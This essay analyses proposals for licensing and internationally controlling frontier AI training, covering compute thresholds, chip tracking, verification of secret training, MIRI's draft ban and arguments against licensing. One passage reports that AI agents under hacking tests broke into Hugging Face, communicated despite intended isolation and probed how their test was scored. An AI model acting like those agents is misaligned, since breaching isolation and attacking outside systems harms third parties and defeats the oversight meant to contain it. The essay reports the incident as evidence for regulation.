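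The firm licence would apply to any company that trains models with more than a set amount of computation, though the authors give no figure. It would require good security, a record of compliance, and adherence to official guidance on sharing models. Requiring a clean record makes the consequences of a breach more severe, because a developer that ignored the conditions on one model could lose the right to train the next.

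Sites above a set size, such as 1,000 high-grade chips, would need a data centre licence. It would require the operator to account for every high-grade chip it bought from a manufacturer, protect customers' models against attack, and report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes.

The operator's duty to refuse unlicensed customers links the three licences. Northmere must check that Larkfield has both a firm licence and approval for the particular model. If Northmere ignored a missing approval, it could lose its own licence and with it all its other customers. Larkfield could buy its own chips instead, but with more than 1,000 of them it would become a data centre operator and need the third licence.

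Trager and colleagues rely on hardware because it is easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy. Only one developer can use a chip at a time. The IAIO could keep an international record of who owns AI chips and where they are, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. If Estmark reported 50,000 chips and manufacturers' records showed deliveries of 80,000, the IAIO would know to ask about the other 30,000.

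The authors would add new forms of legal liability to the licences. They think existing American law is inadequate because someone harmed by a badly made model might struggle even to establish the right to sue.

### Whether the thresholds catch the right models

The figures of 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 chips were only examples, but they are poorly matched on current hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s will reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days, and 200 will reach it in about 73.

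Under the example figures, a data centre with 200 chips would need no licence, so it would have no duty to turn away an unlicensed customer or report the training run. The developer would still be breaking the law, but the regulator would lose its best chance of finding out. Trager and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a limit on operations per second might work better than a count of chips. ControlAI's British scheme sets such a limit at 10^17, the rated speed of only about 50 H100s.

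Better training methods create a harder problem. If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that first took *C* FLOP will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. With a threefold improvement each year, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP will need 10^24/27, or about 3.7 × 10^22, after three years. The new model can do everything the old one could and is presumably as dangerous, but its developer needs no licence. On the assumptions above, about six H100s could train it in three months.

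Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly two to six times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. It found savings of between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes this method as "quite unreliable".

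| Improvement each year | FLOP needed after three years for what once took 10^24 | Time on 200 H100s at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 × 10^23 | 9 days |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 days |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 hours |
| 10 times | 10^21 | under 2 hours |

A threefold improvement is therefore a moderate assumption, but it may not hold for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gains depend on scale. Over the decade, the gain for very small models (around 10^16 FLOP) may have been only about 20-fold, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, most of the measured gain came from one design change, the move to the transformer. Progress can evidently come in jumps, and developers with little hardware may benefit less from it.

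The largest training runs now far exceed the example threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released months before the IAIO proposal, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 times the threshold. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out that developers often do not disclose this number, so newer models may have used more. A licensing law would require developers to report it to a regulator.

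A threshold of 10^24 would now take in many models well behind the frontier. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25, in a list that seems to stop in mid-2025, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. Even a threshold of 10^26 would soon cover many models. Epoch's median projection is about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though its more extreme scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. Hardware is unlikely to keep the numbers down. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, which is equivalent to over 400 runs a month at 10^24.

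Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds. But better algorithms reach the same abilities with less computation, so a regulator that wants to keep covering those abilities has to lower its threshold. Computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold that started at 10^24 operations would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^26 after three years to keep covering only the leading models. To keep covering the same abilities, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22.

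Trager and colleagues want the threshold adjusted for better algorithms, which implies lowering it. This makes sense if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, since a cheap model with that ability is as dangerous as an expensive one. But a lower threshold would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a developer with a handful of chips could train such a model without using a licensed data centre. The three licences are better suited to controlling who gets a dangerous ability first than who gets it cheaply a few years later. Governments would have to use the time in between to prepare, for instance by fixing the software that the new models could attack.

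Training computation is only a rough guide to ability, even among the largest models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. Regulators can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but not as a substitute for examining them.

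### Trade as the penalty

The IAIO would have no power to fine anyone. Its certificate would matter because states would make trade depend on it.

Certified states would allow the import or sale of AI products only if every jurisdiction in the supply chain was certified. Trager and colleagues would also apply this rule to goods that companies developed with the help of AI. If Estmark lost its certification, Velden might have to refuse a washing machine because the manufacturer had used Larkfield's model to design the motor.

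A customs officer can't see any of this by looking at the washing machine. Forestry has a similar problem, because wood from a well-managed forest looks like any other wood. The Forest Stewardship Council deals with it by certifying each company that handles the wood on its way to the shop. Trager and colleagues mention methods of marking digital products that might support a similar system for AI, but they admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

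Export limits look easier to enforce. Certified states would refuse to sell specialised chips, AI models and AI products to uncertified ones. Export-control groups for weapons technology already have a "no undercut" policy, under which members don't sell a buyer the same goods that another member has refused it. A certificate would probably not guarantee access to chips, since governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too.

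In the weaker version of the scheme, each state would decide whether to impose these trade limits. In the stronger version, a state would have to put them into its law to be certified. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, presents a commitment to the import ban as one of the standards. The full paper treats it as an option and discusses the risks.

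The stronger version appeals because it makes punishment automatic. States often fail to enforce international agreements because each would rather another state suffer the consequences of a dispute. If every member's law already forbids trade with uncertified states, no government has to volunteer to act first. Members that wanted to spare an offender would have to organise to change the rules.

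Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version would take more political will to set up, and that a single important departure could start a cascade. They don't describe the steps, but one possible sequence starts with the United States leaving. The law of every remaining member would then forbid American AI products and chip sales to American companies. Most of the frontier models those members use are American, so some members would repeal their trade limits to keep access, and would lose their certification by doing so. The others would then have to cut off those states as well, or repeal their own limits. Trager and colleagues think the agreement might fall back to the weaker version, "if it survived at all". The automatic penalty would therefore work well against a small state, but could destroy the agreement if a very large one left.

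They would nonetheless start with a small group, perhaps just a few major players, and use the trade limits to draw in others. They wanted a global summit to set milestones for the regime, with agreement on its structure within six months. They cite as a precedent the 1944 convention that created ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month. But they acknowledge that talks between states with divergent interests usually take longer, and most of those 52 governments were fighting on the same side in a world war.

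### Small states and the governing board

A small country that asked the IAIO to monitor its firms would save the cost of building its own technical agency, updating it whenever the standards changed and protecting the secrets it collected. Foreign customers might also trust the IAIO's findings more than the country's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, illustrated this point with lifts, saying that people trust an inspection notice less if the building's owner signed it.

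This service would weaken the separation that the rest of the design depends on. The IAIO's inspectors would be inside these firms after all, with the same opportunity to learn secrets. The organisation would also be judging a system that it partly ran. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be cheaper for countries that use the service, but part of the saving would come from the certifier relying on its own earlier work. A separate team would have to do the certifying for others to put much trust in the result.

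The governing board is harder to design than it was for nuclear energy. The states with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them, so they could agree on what the IAEA was for. The leading AI states are rivals, and some might use the IAIO's monitoring to learn what the others' companies can do. Trager and colleagues are therefore unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the United Nations. They lean towards an independent non-profit organisation, like the body that administers internet domain names, or a partnership of governments and private groups, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. Such bodies can act faster than a UN body, but governments are more likely to question their legitimacy.

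The proposed seats follow the model of the IAEA, whose board reserves ten places for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The holders can change as other countries advance. Weighted votes or decisions by consensus would also give powerful states more influence, without which they might refuse to join. The remaining places would go to technical experts, civil society and states without frontier developers. Reserved seats would let the governments with the most to lose from a strict audit help run the auditor, a problem the proposal doesn't address.

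### The exclusion of military AI

The scheme excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues regard military AI as extremely dangerous, but give several reasons for starting with civilian AI. Companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the federal government about $3 billion. Civilian rules were already under discussion in the main AI states, while arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues also hope that civilian safety standards will become a minimum for military systems, and that inspectors can later reuse the monitoring techniques.

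Governments could use the exclusion to get round the rules. If Estmark's defence ministry trained a model itself, it would need no IAIO licence, however large the model was and however good at breaking into other countries' networks. A government that expected its regulator to refuse a company's application could take over the project. The boundary is also unclear for companies that sell to armed forces. If the test is who built the model, one that Larkfield built for the public and later sold to the army would be civilian. Elsewhere, though, the paper says the test is how people use the technology, which would make the same model civilian in a hospital and military in a missile system.

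### Belfield's international agency

Another plan keeps national regulators but gives the international inspectors more to do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectors. The agency would write common standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and help countries get access to the technology and its benefits.

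National regulation would grow in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval before both training and release. Data centres would report their usage and later admit auditors. Trager and colleagues want something similar from national governments, but Belfield expects his compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP to rise over time so that it covers only a few models.

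The main difference is that the IAIO's international staff would normally judge governments, while those of Belfield's agency would monitor individual firms and computing sites, though he describes this as a spectrum. Belfield's agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with what they have promised. Later it might send coded challenges to chips over the internet to check whether they are in use, without learning what they are computing. On-site inspections would come last, and only at the largest sites. Inspectors might open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. This would expose far fewer secrets than testing the models, but it wouldn't show whether a model was safe. Belfield doesn't expect inspections soon. The IAEA agreed its model terms for them only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded.

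To make states cooperate, he proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. He suggests that the aviation and shipping bodies lack this backing, but Trager and colleagues already add chip export limits to their version of those bodies, so the two plans are closer than he suggests. His plan is more practical in one respect, because it doesn't rely on banning imports of AI products and so customs officers wouldn't have to check goods such as washing machines for AI.

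Belfield thinks chip limits have a good chance of working because only a few countries can make the most advanced chips or the equipment for producing them: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Any chips a state stockpiled would be out of date within a few years. He concedes that the case for the whole plan would be much weaker if training methods improved greatly or developers learned to spread a training run across many small sites.

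The threefold yearly saving in compute threatens his plan less than it threatens a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because he is concerned with much larger models. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, using as much electricity as a city of a million people, is possible by 2030. At a threefold improvement each year, it would take about five and a half years before anyone could get the same ability from a run the size of Grok 4's. That would give an agency that caught the first such model a useful head start.

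Belfield expects the agency's members to be American allies, without China. He cites hostility between the US and China, China's objections to the existing chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such a group could agree more quickly and would control the supply of chips. But it would have no inspectors in China, the country most likely to build a frontier model outside the rules, and developers in member countries could keep arguing that their Chinese competitors faced no such limits.

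## The case for an international body that approves or halts training

Under both the IAIO and Belfield's plan, each national government would still decide whether a training run could start. Other states would learn of a bad decision afterwards, and their remedy would be slow. Estmark had a year to fix its regulator before losing its certification. Larkfield's training run took about two months, so Estmark could have let six such runs finish in a row before anyone penalised it.

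Some proposals would let an international body approve or halt the training of frontier models. Their supporters argue that a state racing its rivals may approve a training run it ought to refuse, and that a model can do harm before anyone releases it.

### Why a government might approve a dangerous model

Suppose Estmark's regulator thinks Larkfield's next model is too dangerous to train, but a developer in a rival country is only six months behind. If Estmark refuses, it loses its lead and the world gets a similar model anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

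Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. Invented numbers can illustrate when this would be true. Suppose a government values everything it has at 100 and believes that a race carries a 10% chance of losing it all, a danger that mutual restraint would remove. The expected loss from racing is then 10. If its rival will hold back, the government should race only if the lead is worth more than 10. But if the rival will race regardless, holding back gives up the lead and leaves much of the danger in place, so even a frightened government may race.

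Much therefore depends on how valuable the lead is. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher suggests that at the extreme it has no value. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over an enemy, but a superintelligence (an AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) that escaped control would kill its owner too. A government that expects to stay in control of its models will value the lead much more highly. Either way, each side needs to know that the other has stopped, and neither will trust the other's regulator to confirm it.

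An incident in July 2026 supports the worry that AI models can cause harm before they are released. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published an independent investigation. METR found that hundreds of agents took part and communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

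The attack happened while the agents were being tested, and no customer had misused them, so a rule that applied only when OpenAI offered a model to the public would not have covered it. A licence to train might not have prevented it either, because the agents had already been trained. The regulator would also have needed power over testing, such as the power to require stronger isolation. A national regulator could have that power, so the incident is better evidence for regulating models before release than for regulating them internationally.

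Scher and colleagues give another reason for acting before training. Until a dangerous model exists, governments only have to watch the places where someone could train it. Once it exists, they also have to control everyone who runs a copy, which would take far more invasive measures.

### A treaty with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the international proposals published since 2023 and proposes its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and corporate governance. The three audits cover different failures. A well-tested model is still dangerous if a thief can copy it, and good test results achieve little if managers ignore them.

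An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Otherwise, training would continue under supervision.

The treaty could begin with existing institutes that test AI models. By early 2025 Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada all had one or something similar. But testing models is very different from stopping them, and the American institute, CAISI, has no power to block a release. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the British institute has said evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe, so the network of institutes would have to order pauses on evidence well short of proof.

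Any such network also needs a voting rule. If a single institute can order a pause, the most cautious member decides for everyone. If all of them must agree, the developer's home institute can block a pause to protect the developer, and the racing problem returns.

There is little agreement on how much training compute should trigger international oversight. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in earlier proposals, a ten-thousandfold range. Several of these are much lower than the thresholds in domestic law. They also found disagreement about how often to revise the thresholds. One proposal has states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them, while Heim and Koessler, two researchers on compute thresholds, think revisions may be needed every couple of months, which is more often than the yearly pace treaty members are used to.

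### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has published a full draft of an international agreement that would be much stricter. It is mainly a prohibition, under which states could permit training only below a computation ceiling that dozens of existing models already exceed.

The reason is that Scher and colleagues think nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values. If they are right, no examination could justify a licence for the most advanced models, however good the examiner. But if tests can separate safe models from dangerous ones, most of the case for a general ban disappears.

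| Training run | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model made before the agreement | Prohibited |

Larkfield's run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be 50 times the ceiling of 10^24, so Estmark could not approve it, however good its regulator. Even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using them, partly because developers have published the weights of many, and nobody can recall published weights. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop developers from turning those older models into much better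 ones.

Scher and colleagues limit computation only as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which they would prefer to limit directly. The draft allows exceptions for work such as self-driving cars and medical technology, some of which could exceed the computation limit under supervision.

The states in the agreement would set up a Coalition Technical Body to run the system. Before a training run in the middle band began, the state would have to report it to the body and provide all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. The body's staff could inspect the code and data on site, with a log of what they looked at. They would also agree in advance on small changes that the developer could make during the run. If the staff did not get enough access, they could refuse permission for the run.

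An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list, because an unfamiliar method might have come from secret research.

The technical body would continue to supervise a training run after approving it. It could ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it saw worrying abilities or behaviour, it could pause that run or a whole class of similar runs until it judged them safe.

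An Executive Council would sit above the technical body. Its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This partly addresses the concern that thresholds would be revised too slowly, although either country could still block a permanent change.

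A ceiling on computation would not stay effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to a third each year, so they would also restrict research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Without that restriction, after three years a developer with sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, could train a model as capable as today's 10^24 FLOP models in less than a month.

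### How inspectors would look for undeclared training

A developer that meant to break the rules would not file a report, so the search for secret training would begin with the chips. The search would resemble the IAIO's record of chip owners, but with far more detail and a much lower limit.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would find every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and put it in a declared site, where it would be monitored. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Large data centres could stay in place under their present owners. States would give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and get approval for it. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical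 body had certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep them.

Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the declared site. This is practical because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Scher and colleagues admit that China's own emerging supply chain is an exception.

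At the declared sites, inspectors would have to determine whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body could limit how fast chips communicate, since large training runs depend on fast communication between them. If nobody could verify how a site's chips were being used, the site would have to shut down.

To find hidden sites, governments would compare sales records with declared stocks, look for unusual electricity use, and interview technicians who build data centres. Informants would have protected channels for reporting violations. A state could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The United States and China would also keep using their intelligence agencies to check on each other.

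Scher and colleagues are frank about how far this would work. They think a site with 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On their assumption that training achieves half of a chip's rated speed, those sizes can be turned into training times:

| Hidden H100 chips | Chance of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues | Time to reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP | Time to match GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) |
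|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably good | About 28 hours | About 25 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | About 12 days | About 8 months |
| 100 | Below this, quite difficult | About 4 months | Nearly 7 years |

Even with 10,000 chips, a secret run on the scale of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take more than a year and a half. The search for hidden chips would therefore probably catch a state trying to match the largest known runs. It would be much less reliable against a state that wanted to go moderately over the ceiling, because that would take only two weeks with a number of chips that inspectors might never find. This is another reason for the restrictions on research, which are meant to keep runs of that size harmless.

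Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one of their schemes, data centres would install equipment built only for verification. The states would also set up a data centre, checked by all of them, to analyse the evidence without revealing private information. Neither the equipment nor the shared data centre has been built yet. The researchers are less hopeful about mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, because states would resist detailed checks for political reasons.

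### Plans between a ban and national licences

Under ControlAI's scheme for Britain, a national regulator would license training above 10^25 FLOP. Larkfield's run could therefore go ahead in Britain with permission, whereas MIRI's agreement would forbid it everywhere. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, has also proposed international controls with Akash Wasil. Scholefield and colleagues describe two of these proposals, a treaty with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP.

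These documents don't form one consistent plan, since a British regulator would license models that only the consortium could build. Still, ControlAI's position falls somewhere between national licensing and MIRI's position. Private companies would keep building powerful models under a national licence, but governments would jointly build the most powerful ones. MIRI wants nobody to build those until researchers have solved the safety problems.

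Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three kinds of regime. In a non-proliferation regime, states that have a technology stop it from spreading to others, as Belfield's chip agreement would. In a verification regime, states check that others keep to agreed limits. An international monopoly puts the work in a shared institution, as Miotti and Wasil's consortium would. MIRI's draft combines the first two, because members would inspect one another and deny chips to non-members.

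Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that it was too soon to tell which of the three was most feasible for AI. Their conclusion carries some weight because one of them, Robert Trager, also led the IAIO proposal and might have been expected to favour it. But they found that a variety of policies would yield a high return under all three. Tracking advanced chips looks like one such policy, since under any of the three it would help identify who could train a large model.

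International lawyers have recently supported the case for verification too. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. If so, rivals would have an alternative to trusting each other. But a national licence could impose such constraints just as well as an international one, so this doesn't settle who should approve a training run.

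Governments are discussing much milder measures. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* describes the proposals at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, which included global principles from Britain, a framework convention from Singapore, and mandatory testing and incident reporting from Germany and Singapore. More than 30 countries backed a declaration that called for exploring whether the world needs a new AI institution. None of these would give an international body the power to refuse a training run. MIRI also expects such a power to be established in stages, starting with limited exchanges of information and advance notice of major runs between the United States and China.

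### Inspectors in the laboratory

Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO so that foreign inspectors would normally stay out of laboratories. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials would be on site, and the technical body's staff would see all the code and data. Inspectors could not take away storage devices or data, but they could still leak what they remembered. The ban reduces this risk a little, because no laboratory would be training a new frontier model with secrets worth stealing, but methods that work on a medium-sized model may still be valuable to a competitor or an army.

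An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, describes how the same problem limited the nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much uncertainty it could accept and how many opportunities for espionage it would give the other side, not on a scientific calculation. They left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. An AI treaty could similarly cover large data centres but leave out smaller or military ones, where anyone breaking the treaty would go.

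Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose this kind of agreement altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published their paper, objects to treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose technology and the rivalry as an industrial competition over its inputs. This is a good argument against counting models, which anyone can copy. It works less well against MIRI's draft, which counts chips, one of the main inputs. The draft is weak against anything that can replace chips, such as a better training method that inspectors can't see.

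### Who would be giving up control

Estmark would have no vote on the Executive Council that MIRI proposes, yet American and Chinese inspectors could veto its training runs. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that it reflects which states hold power and can change the rules quickly. The council could admit other states later.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, spreads power more widely. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected from different regions. Most decisions need only a majority. Smaller states would gain some influence, and the United States could be outvoted on a matter it regarded as vital.

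The difference matters most for inspections of a superpower. In MIRI's later draft, the council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus. Read literally, that lets the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own sites, which a majority could order under the earlier text. The later draft compensates by relying on each country's spies, which may satisfy the two superpowers but gives Estmark little assurance.

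Members would refuse AI chips to governments that did not join and could impose sanctions on them. As a last resort, members could make targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. No licensing system goes nearly that far, and a government that doubts the danger of superintelligence will see these measures as a threat rather than a safeguard.

Scher and colleagues also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

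### When the one decision is wrong

Mutual recognition already weakens the second check that separate regulators provide, and a single international decision would remove it. A mistaken approval or refusal would apply everywhere. A ceiling set too high would expose every member to dangerous models, while one set too low would deny them all any advances in medicine or science that the forbidden models could have brought.

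Requiring two inspectors to agree before a training run can proceed makes them less likely to approve a dangerous run but more likely to block a safe one. Suppose each inspector has a one-in-five chance of missing a real danger and the same chance of wrongly refusing a safe run, and their errors are independent. Both would miss a danger only 4% of the time, but at least one would refuse a safe run 36% of the time. In practice they would look at the same code and test results, so they would often miss the same dangers. An inspector might also refuse a safe run because it would help the other country.

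MIRI would accept many wrongful refusals because it compares them with human extinction. In its view, separate national regulators offer no protection against a model that could kill everyone, because only one lenient regulator needs to approve it. For a model that could cause serious but limited harm, such as helping criminals to attack hospitals, the comparison is much closer. Countries can recover and learn from one regulator's mistake, but if an international body wrongly refuses a model, nobody can discover that it was safe.

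## The case against government licences, and the substitutes proposed

Opponents of licensing think that even a national regulator should not have the power to refuse a model, though many still want some oversight. The most developed alternative comes from Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he rejects both a hands-off policy and a licence.

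### One office for every risk

Ball's first objection is about scope: Ball struggles to imagine how a single licensing body could deal with the range of risks from frontier models. The FDA assesses whether a drug is safe and whether it works. A frontier model can write software, advise a chemist or draft a contract, and it can do harm in each of these roles.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that a regulator with power over every model would give teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who may lose work to AI, one place to lobby. They might ask it to require a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with their work, an idea Ball found in a Nevada bill. He thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. He also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The office that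 enforces American export controls on AI chips is short of money and runs on outdated computer systems, even though it has had support from both parties.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the licence should be narrow. Amodei would let the government block a model on only four grounds, and an agency testing for those four dangers wouldn't need to know anything about contracts. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the laboratory chiefs it compared, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, all had in mind a small class of models that could cause catastrophic or strategic harm.

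Ball's own plan supports this reply. He wants the government to fund specialised tests for national security risks, and he wants a statute to limit his proposed oversight commission to physical injury and loss of property. If a statute can limit his commission to a short list of harms, it can limit a licensing agency in the same way. His point about lobbying is harder to answer, because once an agency can block a release, every group with a grievance has a reason to ask Congress to add a fifth ground for doing so.

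### The cost of getting in

A small developer may need almost as many people as a large one to prepare a model for examination. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the annual pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million. If an examination occupied twenty such engineers for a year, the $20 million cost would add 2% to the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion and 40% to that of one that spends $50 million.

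Delay may also hurt newcomers more than established companies. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Ball explains that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a one-month wait uses up a quarter of it. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a new one may have nothing else to sell.

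Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ball is less worried, observing that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. But that record may be a poor guide now that the heads of several leading laboratories are asking for federal rules.

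The obvious answer is to exempt small developers. Thomas would regulate only developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 FLOP, and anyone who can afford such a run can afford the paperwork. But as Ball points out, a fixed threshold covers more firms as training gets cheaper. Hassabis would avoid this by defining frontier models by their test scores and raising the qualifying score as the field advances. Models that fell below the new score would then escape review, however dangerous they remained, as they would under a rising compute threshold.

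No frontier licence has been in force long enough to show how many firms it would keep out. The American review of 2026 favoured the big developers, but mainly because only they had seen the rules. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage.

### Reward and punishment

A government that can block a model's release can use that power to help its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, as a "trusted partner", while refusing it to the Democrats. A president could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family had invested. Officials might demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. The public might never find out, because the American framework is secret.

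These cases are hypothetical, but the administration has a real quarrel with Anthropic. The Department of Defense has been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and in June the Department of Commerce put its models under export controls. But the evidence that the export controls were a punishment is weak. An *Economist* leader that Mint reprinted in 2026 says fears of a grudge eased when the administration appeared to restrict OpenAI too. The Department of Commerce lifted its ban on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic changed the model's safeguards. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos.

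In *What Should Be Done*, Ball describes a more ordinary failure. Officials did not know what safety standard would satisfy them, so he expected them to refuse every request until they had one. They had hired someone with experience at both OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired him within days. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, so Ball was too pessimistic about the outcome. But developers still had no published standard to work towards.

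Rasser replies that officials improvise because they have no proper agency. The summer's events fit his account well. TechCentral points out that the government had to stretch export rules written for physical goods to cover an online service. Thomas also argues that the alternative to designing a regulator is more improvised intervention. Even the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

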